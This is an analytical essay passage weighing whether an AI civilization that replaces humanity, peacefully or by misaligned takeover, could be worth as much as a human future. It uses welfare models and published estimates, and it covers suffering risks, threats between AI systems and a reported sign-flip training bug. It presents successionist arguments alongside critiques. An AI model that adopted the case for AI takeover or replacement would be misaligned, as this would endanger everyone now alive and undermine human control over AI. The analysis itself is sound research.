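### The comparison with generations

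Barnett compares AI replacing humanity to one human generation replacing another. Everyone now alive will die, and people with different values will run the world. We consider each death a loss, but we don't say the future has lost its value because different people will live in it. He argues that if AI systems took over from us, one group of intelligent beings would again die out and another would carry on civilization, and that this would not obviously be much worse than the usual process.

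The comparison is most convincing when the handover is peaceful, as it would be if people lived out their lives, chose to have no children, and left the world to AI systems they had raised and taught. The handover would then take nothing from those people that they would otherwise have kept. That leaves Shiller's question of whether human or AI heirs would have better lives.

If the takeover is violent, the comparison with generational turnover works for later generations but not for the present one. People who die of old age have had a full life, whereas most victims of a takeover would lose decades. If a group of thirty-year-olds killed everyone older and took their property, nobody would call it ordinary turnover, even though the killers were human and civilization carried on. Barnett accepts this and counts the deaths as a disaster. So the analogy can only support giving AI successors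 the value that later human generations would have had, about a third of the total in Jones's calibration.

Even for later generations, critics dispute that AI systems would be like children. Parents and children share genes and a culture, and their lives overlap for decades, so each generation can influence the next. People care about the future partly because they expect their descendants to go on valuing friendship, music and fairness in some form. A misaligned AI might value none of these. Barnett replies that human data and human methods will have shaped future AI systems, so they will not be arbitrary minds. The researcher at the symposium expressed the same thought when he said the human spirit would live on.

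An AI can learn from people's writing what they value without coming to value it, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well. If training did pass on human values, the AI would be closer to a real descendant, and its civilization would deserve more weight. The analogy between AI systems and children can't by itself show that an AI civilization is worth as much as a human one, because it assumes the similarity that the planner wanted to investigate.

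*Unpicking extinction* argues that whether humanity's replacement is bad depends on how it happens. If humanity gradually turned into something else, our species would go extinct biologically without anything bad having happened. But even enhanced humans would be murderers if they wiped out the rest of humanity, and the essay doubts that anyone could see their own murderer as a worthy successor. This objection seems right for the first survivors but has less force for their distant descendants, who would have killed nobody.

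### Whether intelligence or success confers worth

Some successionists think a successor deserves its place because it is more intelligent or because it wins. Guillaume Verdon is the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible. He says he has faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems and, according to Vox, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Shapiro thinks the case for machines deserves consideration, since nothing in science requires humans to remain superior. Machines could redesign their bodies and minds, while people have to wait for evolution to change their bodies.

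However, evolution selects for leaving copies, not for worth. A virus that killed every mammal would have succeeded in evolutionary terms, but nobody would call the result progress. If winning conferred worth, every takeover would be justified as soon as it happened, and nobody could say that the wrong AI had won. Faggella and Shiller avoid this problem by describing what the successor must be like.

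Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's post, asks whether the dinosaurs would have argued that their extinction was bad, although it may have contributed to the rise of mammals and eventually humans. The example shows that the opinion of those who are replaced isn't the only one that counts. But we approve of the outcome because it included things like music, medicine and love, not because mammals replaced dinosaurs. We wouldn't approve in the same way if the asteroid had left only bacteria, even though the bacteria would have been just as successful.

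Intelligence is a better reason to value AI successors, because a more intelligent being may be able to understand and enjoy more. But few people believe that a cleverer person's pain matters more, or that the cleverest people may take what they like from everyone else. On most accounts of welfare, intelligence matters when it makes a life go better for the one living it. Whether it does this for an AI depends on whether the AI can feel, or at least has desires that can be fulfilled.

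Judging successors by a precise measure of intelligence or complexity can lead to implausible conclusions. A discussion of *Alignment and succession* considers formulas that measure the value of the universe by its entropy or by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it. Random noise has very high Kolmogorov complexity because no program can compress it. One participant concludes that we should distrust any formula that gives its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers. The same participant defends a milder successionism, in which people might one day prefer particular AI systems because they recognize them as compassionate and poetic beings, with qualities that people already admire.

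Samuel objects to judging value from a cosmic point of view. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good reason for people to refuse to be replaced, but a weaker reason for saying that the successor world would be worth nothing, because the lives of conscious AI systems could also be valuable to those systems.

### Whether consent matters

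Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Jacobin that people such as Sutton want to play "dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime. His objection would hold even if the gamble were likely to turn out well, because one person may choose to risk their own life for a magnificent successor, but the other eight billion people have not agreed to the risk.

The models don't account for this complaint. Apart from any fear and pain, total welfare is the same whether people chose extinction or had it forced on them. An economist who thinks consent matters can add a penalty for an involuntary takeover, as for the wrong of killing. That penalty lowers the value of the takeover but not of the civilization that follows, because a happy AI born a thousand years later would be just as happy even if its ancestors took power by force.

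Faggella's standard refers to a successor that people would gladly prefer, but people differ in their preferences, and a symposium of enthusiasts can't consent for everyone else. Many of the Americans whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed did not want developers to build AI systems with feelings at all. If the standard required everyone's actual agreement, probably no AI would ever meet it. The standard could instead require only that people would agree once they fully understood the successor, but then the successor's supporters could claim that agreement on everyone's behalf, and objectors could not prove them wrong.

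Peaceful replacement comes closest to satisfying everyone. If every person freely chose to have no children, replacement would violate nobody's rights and could be permissible. The planner would still have to judge whether it was an improvement, by comparing the AI civilization with the human generations that would otherwise have lived.

### A high standard and a misaligned AI

If a world of AI successors is worth as much as the human future without advanced AI, there is no limit to the risk the planner will accept. But replacement is desirable only if the successor world is worth more than a future in which AI goes well and people survive. Shiller and Faggella both make this stronger claim about particular kinds of AI. The catastrophe in an economic model produces a different kind, an AI that escaped its developers' control.

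The distinction matters because the planner must multiply the value of a worthy successor by the chance of getting one. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50 percent chance of being conscious, a 50 percent chance of continuing to develop new kinds of experience if it is conscious, and a 20 percent chance of treating other minds decently if it does both. Its chance of meeting all three requirements is 5 percent. If a worthy civilization would be worth twice the human future and any other would be worth nothing, the average ratio of the AI future's value to the human future's is 0.1. Jones's cutoff then rises only from 4.9 percent to 5.4 percent. These probabilities are invented, but each extra requirement can only lower the combined chance. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to argue that a worthy civilization would be vastly better than ours, perhaps by a factor of dozens, and would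 then face the problems that enormous values create for any planner.

A demanding successionist also has another reason to avoid a misaligned AI takeover. If humanity survives, it can take its time and build a worthy successor later, but a misaligned AI that seizes control now would probably prevent that. In the simple gamble, the human future was worth 100 without advanced AI and 125 with it. If a worthy successor is worth 200 and a misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of being one, the successor world is worth 20 on average. The cutoff is then 25/105, or 24 percent, slightly above the original 20 percent.

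Now suppose that a surviving humanity would eventually hand over to a worthy successor, and that this prospect adds 100 to both futures in which people keep control, raising their values to 200 and 225. The misaligned successor is still worth 20, so the cutoff falls to 25/205, or 12 percent. This planner hopes for replacement but accepts less risk than one who thinks AI successors are worth nothing. The cutoff would disappear only if a misaligned AI were certain to be worthy. Sutton's version assumes something close to this, which Faggella's standard rejects.

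## Estimating a partial value for an AI civilization

Many people expect a civilization of AI successors to have some value, but less than a human one. A planner who agrees still needs a number for the successor ratio r, and can get one by splitting r into parts that are easier to think about.

### Five factors

A simple version multiplies five numbers:

r = c · s · N · g · (w/u)

- c is the chance that the catastrophe leaves a working AI civilization and not a dead world.
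- s is the chance that its members are sentient, on which experts disagree widely.
- N is the number of minds its resources could support, as a multiple of the human population in a future without advanced AI.
- g is the share of those resources that its goals direct towards supporting minds, as opposed to something like paperclips.
- w/u is the welfare of each AI mind divided by the welfare of each person.

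Suppose an economist guesses that c is 0.8 and s is 0.4. The economist also guesses that the civilization could support ten times as many minds as there would be people, that it spends only a tenth of its resources on them, and that each mind is half as well off as a person. The ratio is then 0.16, and Jones's cutoff for faster growth alone rises from 4.9 percent to 5.8 percent. All five guesses are invented, so the table varies them one at a time over ranges that someone could plausibly defend.

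| Factor | Guess | Range | Successor ratio | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance a civilization follows (c) | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 5.4% to 6.0% |
| Chance of sentience (s) | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 5.1% to 7.4% |
| Relative welfare (w/u) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2 | 0.03 to 0.64 | 5.0% to 12% |
| Share spent on minds (g) | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.8 | 5.0% to 20% |
| Relative number of minds (N) | 10 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 0.002 to 16 | 4.9% to no limit |

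The number of minds matters most because it has no natural maximum. The chance of a civilization, the chance of sentience and the share spent on minds can't exceed 1, and raising all three to 1 would increase the ratio only from 0.16 to 5. Sentience gets far more attention from philosophers than population does, yet moving it from 10 to 90 percent adds little more than two points to the cutoff. (If average welfare were negative, a larger population would make the successor world worse in the same proportion.)

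Multiplying averages like this is safe only if the factors are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose sentient AI systems would spend a quarter of their resources on supporting minds, and unsentient ones would support no minds that can feel anything. With a 40 percent chance of sentience, the average share is a tenth, as in the example. But all of that share comes from the cases where the AI systems are sentient, so the economist should multiply the 0.4 chance of sentience by 0.25 instead of 0.1, which raises the ratio from 0.16 to 0.4. A correlation could also lower the ratio, for instance if the AI systems that expanded fastest cared least about how anyone's life went.

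The first factor also raises the question of what would happen if neither humans nor AI systems existed. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a paper from a research group that studies the long-term future, considers it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilization if only Homo sapiens died out. It also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of space if no intelligent life from Earth did so. An AI civilization that spread widely could displace both. A longtermist who doesn't discount should therefore subtract the value those civilizations would have had from the value of the AI civilization, and an AI civilization of modest value might leave the universe no better off. A planner with Jones's discount rate of 2 percent can ignore the problem, because welfare a thousand years from now counts for only about one 500-millionth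 as much as welfare today.

### Guesses that compare AI with a future under human control

The published estimates are overall guesses, not calculations from factors like these. Most divide by something other than the value of the human future without advanced AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated a partial value for an AI civilization in 2018. He was thinking mainly about what AI systems would do with other stars and galaxies, and much less about what would happen to people on Earth. He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect the flourishing of unaligned AI on its own terms to recover about 25 percent of the expected value that people lose by building it. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or to above 90 percent.

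His denominator is close to the value of the good AI future, U₁. For a figure of this kind the cutoff formula becomes very simple. If k is the successor world's value as a share of U₁, then

δ* = δ₀ / (1−k).

Setting k to 0.25 raises Jones's cutoff from 4.9 to 6.5 percent if AI only speeds up growth, and from 29 to 39 percent if it also halves mortality. Applying Christiano's view to Jones's model this way is rough, because Christiano was considering billions of years and Jones's planner gives almost all of them negligible weight.

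Christiano thinks that people who are happy to let their AI descendants do whatever they like have been comparing them to children, when they could just as well compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, maximizing some strange descendant of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it wants good things, which are easy to confuse. People should not mistreat an AI that deserves moral concern, but the long-run future depends mostly on what the AI wants.

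He nevertheless believes that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors, and gives an example that he admits is implausible. People would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilization, then test whether its members would hand over their own world to another civilization to avoid a high risk of extinction. If they would, people would hand our world over to them. If every civilization did this, the generous ones would swap worlds, which seems much better than each of them running the risk. Nobody would have designed the simulated beings to want what humans want, but they would have evolved in much the same way as humans did, and Christiano doubts that small differences in their history would matter. His 25 percent is therefore an average over very different cases.

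He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth zero, a good successor must be worth at least 90 percent of the aligned future. Even at exactly 90 percent, some risks would not be justified, since Jones's cutoff for faster growth alone is 49 percent.

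In a 2023 online discussion, one of Matthew Barnett's critics estimated that AI systems that seized control would achieve 10 to 30 percent of the value that humans would, compared with 50 to 90 percent for a typical alien civilization. Barnett found this bizarre because developers train AI on human data and try to make it share human values, and aliens would have had neither advantage. But the critic's estimate was for AI systems that had taken over despite those efforts.

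Barnett then gave his own ranking:

| Outcome | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI, built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI, built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built in 100 years | 25% |
| Unaligned AI, built tomorrow | 15% |

Barnett defends parity but values unaligned AI at only 15 percent, well inside his critic's range, though he said he hadn't thought much about the exact figures. He explained the low value by saying that he cares about people who exist now, their relationships and their present values, much of which will be gone in a century. That presumably also explains why he would prefer an unaligned AI to arrive later. The critic values AI less because of what it would do with the universe, whereas much of Barnett's deduction is for what the present generation would lose. An economist who took Barnett's 15 percent and then subtracted a separate penalty for the deaths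 would count the same loss twice.

### What the human future would be worth

In 2024 Barnett set aside his own attachments and concluded that, from a total utilitarian view, aligning AI with human preferences was plausibly about neutral. He gave no figure, but his conclusion implies that an unaligned AI civilization would be worth roughly as much as a future with aligned AI.

Much of Barnett's argument is about the human side of the ratio. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly bring conscious creatures into the world for other purposes, such as food, and many would rather preserve a wilderness than fill it with happy beings. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on their own consumption. Whether the AI systems doing the work were conscious would depend on whether conscious or unconscious systems were cheaper to run, and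 the same would be true in an AI civilization.

A critic objected that someone who sets out to create good lives could get far more welfare from a computer than an economy produces by accident, so the planner should ask who would try. Suppose resources devoted to creating welfare yield 1,000 units each, while all other resources yield 1 unit each by accident. If humans devote 1 percent of their resources to creating welfare and AI systems devote 0.1 percent, the human future scores about 11 and the AI future about 2, a ratio of 0.18. If deliberate effort yielded no more welfare than accident, the ratio would be 1.

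Barnett didn't see why welfare created for others should be more intense than the welfare beings seek for themselves. An AI that makes itself blissful adds as much to the total as one that creates another blissful AI. The critic replied that there might be few selfish beings. If about ten billion people spend the resources of many galaxies on themselves, they will waste most of those resources.

Barnett also asked why humans should be more likely than AI systems to aim at good lives. Another critic replied with a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, in equal measure. Under human control, your values get a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI picks its sets at random, so your values get on average only a millionth of the weight, which makes the AI future a thousand times worse by your standards.

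Barnett returned to his comparison with later human generations, which also form their values anew. The critic answered that those generations would share much more of our background than an AI would. But an AI that learned from human writing would not pick its values entirely at random either. If half the weight of its values stayed on humanity's original list, the AI future would be worth about half as much as the human one, rather than a thousandth. The toy model shows why keeping one's own values looks better than drawing new ones, but it can't be used to estimate how similar the new ones would be.

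### Guesses that compare AI with the best possible future

Nate Soares put the question on a different scale in 2022. He asked how much of the potential value of the reachable universe each kind of future would achieve, and used seven categories:

- Strong Utopia achieves at least 95 percent of the potential.
- Weak Utopia falls short of that but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilizations.
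- Pretty Good is at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh contains a lot of experience and is no worse than an empty universe.
- Unconscious Meh is in the same range but contains little or no experience.
- Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physically possible.

Soares assigned rough probabilities to these categories for humans with aligned superintelligence, humans who never build superintelligence, aliens with aligned superintelligence, and misaligned AI. He expects misaligned AI to do drastically worse than a random alien species and to turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland".

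Unlike a single guess, a distribution shows how much of the average comes from unlikely outcomes. Suppose someone gave a misaligned AI a 1 percent chance of creating Strong Utopia and a 99 percent chance of creating nothing of value. The expected value of the AI future would then be about 1 percent of the potential. That might still be a large share of what humans would achieve without advanced AI, which is the denominator of r.

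Soares thinks humans would do badly if they could never build superintelligence. He guesses a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30 percent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20 percent chance that humans would keep control. If that future were worth 5 percent of the potential and an AI future were worth 1 percent, the ratio of the AI future's value to the human future's would be 0.2. Soares expects misaligned AI to produce almost no value, which would keep the ratio near zero whatever the human future is worth.

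In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also measures the value of a future against an ideal. His "best feasible future" is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century at more than 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10 percent of that future's value. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, which people could easily miss while living very comfortably by today's standards.

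MacAskill treats both misaligned AI takeover and human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. Forethought counts a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100. In the same paper, Forethought accepts that, from many moral perspectives, the value of a takeover is very unlikely to be exactly zero.

"Survival" in this scheme depends on the value of the future, not on whether humans are alive. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a takeover by a valueless superintelligence counts as not surviving even if it kills nobody. By the same definition, if AI systems killed everyone and built a civilization worth 5 percent of the best feasible future, the world would have survived. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems worked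 out the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

| Source | What counts as 100 percent | Value of misaligned or unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | the expected value lost by building unaligned AI | 25%, but possibly 0 or above 90% |
| Barnett's critic, 2023 | a future under human control | 10% to 30% |
| Barnett, 2023 | aligned AI built tomorrow, by his own values | 15% |
| Soares, 2022 | the full potential of the reachable universe | close to zero |
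| MacAskill, 2025 | the best feasible future | roughly zero |

MacAskill may be far more pessimistic about AI than Christiano, but much of the difference between their figures in the last column could come from the scale. MacAskill measures value against the best feasible future. If human survivors would achieve 10 percent of that value, a takeover at the upper edge of "near zero" is worth a hundredth as much as the human future. If they would achieve only 1 percent, the low end of Forethought's range, the same takeover is worth a tenth as much, and an AI civilization worth 1 percent of the best feasible future would match the human one.

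The human future may also be worth less in the cases where AI takes over. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world would achieve 19 percent of the value of the best feasible future and faces a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The badly run world would achieve 1 percent and faces a 38 percent risk. The average future is worth 10 percent, but 95 percent of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the future that a catastrophe destroys is worth only 1.9 percent on average. An AI civilization worth 1 percent would therefore replace about half of the lost value, rather than the tenth implied by the 10 percent average.

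Forethought acknowledges an argument in the other direction. If much better algorithms are possible, AI might improve faster and be more dangerous, but each computer could also produce more value. The futures most at risk would then be the most valuable ones. Forethought finds this argument weaker but considers the matter debatable.

### Why growth matters more than welfare per mind

The five-factor formula uses a fixed number of minds, but a population of AI systems could keep growing. Suppose the AI civilization begins with as many minds as there are people, and certainly exists and is sentient. Human welfare per head is constant at u and AI welfare per head at w. The human population grows at a yearly rate n, the AI population at m, and the planner discounts at ρ. For each person alive at the start, the human future is worth u/(ρ−n). The AI future is worth w/(ρ−m) for each initial mind,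 so

r = (w/u) · (ρ−n) / (ρ−m),

as long as both populations grow more slowly than the discount rate. The table assumes that each AI mind has a tenth of a person's welfare, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the human population is constant.

| Yearly growth of AI population | Successor ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.3 |
| 2.5% | 0.6 |
| 2.7% | 1.0 |
| 2.8% | 1.5 |
| 3% or more | infinite |

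Doubling the welfare of every AI mind doubles the ratio. Raising the growth rate from 2.5 to 2.8 percent multiplies the ratio by two and a half and removes the planner's limit on acceptable risk. No one can forecast the growth of an AI population to within a third of a percentage point. The forecast would also have to hold for centuries, because at 2.8 percent, half of the AI civilization's value arrives after about 350 years, by which time its population is over 16,000 times its starting size.

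The infinite values assume that the AI population grows exponentially forever, which is impossible in a finite region of space, but the ratio can exceed 1 even if growth eventually stops. If the AI population grew by 10 percent a year for 30 years and then stopped, it would be about 20 times its original size and the ratio would be 1.1. If it grew at that rate for 50 years, the ratio would be 4.7.

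A larger population might leave each mind poorer, but a planner who adds up welfare has little reason to avoid it. In Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2, someone with 100 times today's consumption has a flow utility of 6.99, just below the ceiling of 7. If 350 AI minds with the same utility function shared those resources, each would have less than a third of today's consumption and a flow utility of only 3.5, but their total would be 1,225. The ceiling makes Jones's planner cautious about pursuing riches for existing people, and it also makes extra minds a far better use of resources than extra wealth.

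Barnett suggests that this could favour AI over humans, since humans seem to want small populations with high incomes, while AI systems might care more about reproducing. One of his critics thought it at least as likely that they would care less, since most people have children and an AI may have no comparable drive. The growth of the human population matters just as much. If a human civilization, perhaps with digital members, grew at the same rate as the AI one, the ratio would fall back to 0.1, so the result depends much more on which civilization the economist allows to grow than on AI minds themselves.

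Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average welfare, not its size. A planner who averages welfare across everyone alive at each moment would give the AI civilization a ratio of 0.1 at any growth rate. If the planner instead averages across everyone who ever lives, growth lowers the AI civilization's value, because each new AI with low welfare reduces an average that includes all past humans.

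This doesn't always make an average utilitarian more cautious. If AI minds were 20 percent better off than people, a planner who averages welfare at each moment would prefer the AI world to a human future without advanced AI, even if the AI world contained only one mind. Many people find that harder to accept than the total utilitarian's preference for enormous populations.

### Tiny differences in an enormous future

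The uncertainty in these estimates is a problem for Barnett's claim that replacement would be a local disaster and not an astronomical one. Commenters on his 2026 post pointed out that for this to hold, the two civilizations would have to be almost exactly equal in value. With Bostrom's figure of 10²³ future lives, a shortfall of one part in ten trillion is equivalent to losing ten billion lives, more than the number now alive. If the AI civilization were worth 99.9 percent as much as the human one, the long-run loss would be more than ten billion times as large as the death of everyone on Earth.

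None of the estimates above is anywhere near that precise, and neither Barnett's arguments about AI minds nor an appeal to ignorance can establish equality to thirteen decimal places.

The objection also works in reverse. If the AI civilization were better by one part in ten trillion, an impartial planner who added up lives would have to regard killing everyone as worthwhile. The long-run difference between the two civilizations would dominate the decision, but the arithmetic can't establish which one is better, so by itself it is not an argument for caution.

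Barnett replies that people can't predict such effects. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, and nobody would accept a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. He thinks long-term predictions about AI deserve the same scepticism. Someone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future must show that the delay would permanently improve the world's course. If AI systems will end up running the world anyway, delay might only postpone the change, and any difference it made could eventually disappear.

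The strength of this reply depends on whether the effects of a takeover fade. Suppose that in every century there is a 1 percent chance that later events erase the difference between the two civilizations. The chance that the difference lasts a million years is then less than one in 10⁴³, which is too small for even 10²³ lives to make up for. Fading works like a discount rate, and even a low rate can outweigh a very large number of future lives.

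But if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the difference is permanent, the planner must still consider 10²⁰ expected lives, and a shortfall of one part in ten billion outweighs the present generation. A takeover is more plausibly permanent than a housing policy. Extinct humans can't return to power unless someone recreates them, and an AI that controlled the world might be able to keep its own goals from changing. MacAskill argues more generally that decisions that shape the very long run are likely to come soon, because advanced technology would give those in power more control over the future and leave fewer disruptions to undo their choices.

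Barnett can accept all this and still doubt that anyone can use it to make a decision. A permanent difference matters to a decision only if the planner can tell which option makes it more likely and which civilization would be better. His critics need only an estimate that slightly favors one side, because they multiply that small difference by 10²³. He and his critics disagree about whether such a small difference should count as knowledge or as noise in the planner's judgment.

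The economists' models mostly avoid the dispute because they discount future value. With Jones's rate of 2 percent and a constant population, more than 99.9 percent of the value of humanity's future falls within the next 350 years. A shortfall of one part in ten trillion would then be too small to notice.

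## Arguments that misaligned successors are worse than nothing

A model can score an AI civilization at zero, like a dead world, if it is expected to contain nothing of value, but a civilization full of minds in pain would be worse than a dead world. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far.

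An s-risk doesn't always make the value of the successor world negative. If a trillion minds lived well and a billion lived in agony, the agony might exceed all the suffering in history, but a planner who adds up welfare could still value that world highly. The total is negative only if the bad outweighs the good over the whole future.

Negative numbers make sense in the models because zero stands for death, and people regard some conditions as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom put incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed in this category. (Patients sometimes had to imagine these conditions, and might have judged them differently after living with them.)

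In Jones's calibration, a year of ordinary life today is worth 6. If the successor world held as many AI minds as there are people, each with a life worth −6 a year, it would be worth −300, a successor ratio of about −0.9. The cutoff formula would then lower Jones's tolerable risk from 4.9 to 2.6 percent. Ten times as many such minds would lower it to 0.5 percent. As the successor world's value falls without limit, the tolerable risk approaches zero. The suffering would have to begin fairly soon to have these effects, because Jones's planner gives almost no weight to welfare more than a few centuries away.

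### Pain as a means to an end

An AI could cause suffering without wanting to. Pain steers animals away from damage, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have favoured it because it is the simplest mechanism that works. An AI that needed vast numbers of robots or software agents might give them something similar for the same reason. People feel empathy partly because their ancestors raised children and depended on one another, but an AI that ruled alone would have no such history, so it might not care about their suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* compares such indifference to that of slaveholders, most of whom wanted cheap labour rather than suffering but gave their victims' welfare so little weight that they let them suffer.

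Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory of emotions to explain why the workers' suffering might also outweigh their happiness. In this theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, such as running away, while joy prompts play and exploration, which build skills and friendships that become useful later. A ruler that met all its workers' needs and wanted them only to do their jobs would therefore have more use for fear than for joy. Bostrom similarly warns that we can't be sure happy minds will be the most productive, though the economist Robin Hanson expects copies of human minds running on computers to be generally happy.

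Scientific research could also cause suffering. An AI might simulate evolution on many planets to estimate what kinds of aliens it could meet, or simulate people to study their psychology. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them might feel hunger, fear and pain. Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

The main objection is that a capable AI might have no reason to create minds that can suffer. Brian Tomasik, an early writer on s-risks, takes this objection seriously in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. Building the first paperclip factory on a new planet might require adaptable, intelligent robots. Once the factory was running, simple machines could repeat the same steps with few accidents and no predators or hunger. Finished paperclips need no further computation. In people, consciousness seems to accompany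 new and difficult tasks, and an AI that had mastered everything might rarely face such tasks.

Tomasik also argues that simulating a planet in full physical detail would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would have to simplify. It might be able to leave out the details that make a creature feel anything, though nobody knows which details those are.

These points make it more likely that an AI civilization would contain few minds for its size, but a huge civilization could still contain many. The AI would also need a reason to avoid causing suffering if doing so took extra effort or resources. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that respond to differences in how happy they are instead of to pain. If such minds worked as well and took no more effort or resources to build and run, an indifferent AI could just as easily build them, and the value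 of its world might even be positive.

### Threats between powerful agents

AI systems could also use suffering to threaten each other. If one AI cares about suffering and another does not, the second could create minds and threaten to torture them unless the first gave way, even if neither valued the torture for its own sake. A successful threat would cause no suffering, but the Center's beginner's guide notes that the causes of war between rational human opponents could also apply to AI systems. For example, one side might misjudge how much the other will concede, and then carry out a threat that leaves both worse off.

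Threats of this kind require at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about the victims. A single AI that controlled everything and cared only about paperclips would have nobody to threaten, unless it met aliens. Threats therefore matter most when several AI systems share power and developers have partly succeeded in giving one of them humane goals. Sotala and Gloor warn that even a backup goal of reducing suffering, meant to limit the damage if alignment failed, could make an AI a target for threats.

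An AI might also want to hurt others as an end in itself. The beginner's guide suggests that training could favour spiteful behaviour, or that an AI could learn to want revenge from human writing.

### Almost the right values

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. But an AI meant to make people happy needs goals that involve minds, and a mistake in the goals could make those minds miserable. Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a near miss.

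In the first scenario, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximize them, but an error reverses the sign. The AI then minimizes those values and creates the worst world it can. The beginner's guide reports a real but harmless case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

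In the second scenario, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI has a slightly wrong idea of happiness. The minds it creates suffer from depression or other disorders. Tomasik considers this a little more realistic than the sign error. This scenario would also produce far less suffering per mind, because the AI would not be trying to cause any.

Near misses complicate the argument that training on human data makes AI successors more valuable, because the value of the successor world might not rise steadily as the AI's goals get closer to ours. Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a hump-shaped curve. The risk is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, because the AI then pursues something unrelated to minds. It is zero if alignment succeeds completely and highest somewhere in between, but nobody knows where on the curve today's developers are.

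A sign error could also cause far more suffering than a working AI could prevent. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. On that assumption, giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering would do more harm than good on average if the chance of a sign error exceeded one in a million. Developers might lower that chance by never giving the AI a complete description of human values, because an AI without one could not simply reverse it.

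Tomasik does not conclude that near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI with roughly human values might avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip AI would simulate it whenever that was useful. An AI that misunderstood consciousness might also create fewer conscious minds than people would.

A near miss could leave people alive under AI control, in conditions they would want to escape. This would be disempowerment, not replacement, but it could change the decision about whether to build AI, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that older leaders may want to race ahead in the hope of living forever, and that the bet looks much worse once they consider suffering. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, people get 40 more years of life without AI, 1,400 if it succeeds and none if it ends in catastrophe, so building it raises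 life expectancy if the chance of catastrophe is below 97 percent. If one catastrophe in ten instead kept people alive in misery bad enough to cancel 14,000 good years, the average catastrophe would be worth −1,400 years, and the cutoff would fall to 1,360/2,800, or 49 percent.

### Crowding out other civilizations

A successor world without suffering could still be worse than a dead one if it took resources that others would have used well. An engineered disease that killed everyone would leave nearby galaxies open to any aliens who reached them later, whereas an expanding AI would probably keep those aliens out. The online discussion *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact* argues that this makes rogue AI worse than other causes of extinction, provided that aliens share some human values. They might, since curiosity and play could have helped them survive too.

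One participant estimates that preventing an AI that would fill space with nothing worthwhile would be about three times as good as preventing ordinary extinction. The estimate assumes that aliens would eventually settle 70 percent of the space that humanity would otherwise have filled, and would use it just as well. Ordinary extinction would then lose only 30 percent of the value, while the AI would lose all of it. Another participant doubts that every AI catastrophe would produce an expanding AI. If some did not, the difference would be smaller.

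Estimates of the share of our cosmic resources that aliens would settle in our place depend on decision theory as well as astronomy. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess of 84 percent and a cautious estimate of 64 percent. Both assume evidential decision theory, which counts what a choice reveals about the choices of exact copies of us elsewhere in the universe. Universes with more civilizations get more weight because they tend to contain more of these copies. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes and gives most weight to universes where humanity has little competition, so the estimated share would be much lower.

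An AI civilization can be worse than a dead world without lowering the tolerable risk. In the simple gamble, suppose aliens could create value worth 50 if nobody from Earth displaced them. If humans would displace them just as an AI would, the human futures are still worth 100 and 125, and an AI civilization with no value of its own is still worth 0. The cutoff stays at 20 percent, although a dead world would now be worth 50. If humans would leave the aliens room and the AI would not, the human futures rise to 150 and 175, and the cutoff falls to 25/175, or about 14 percent.

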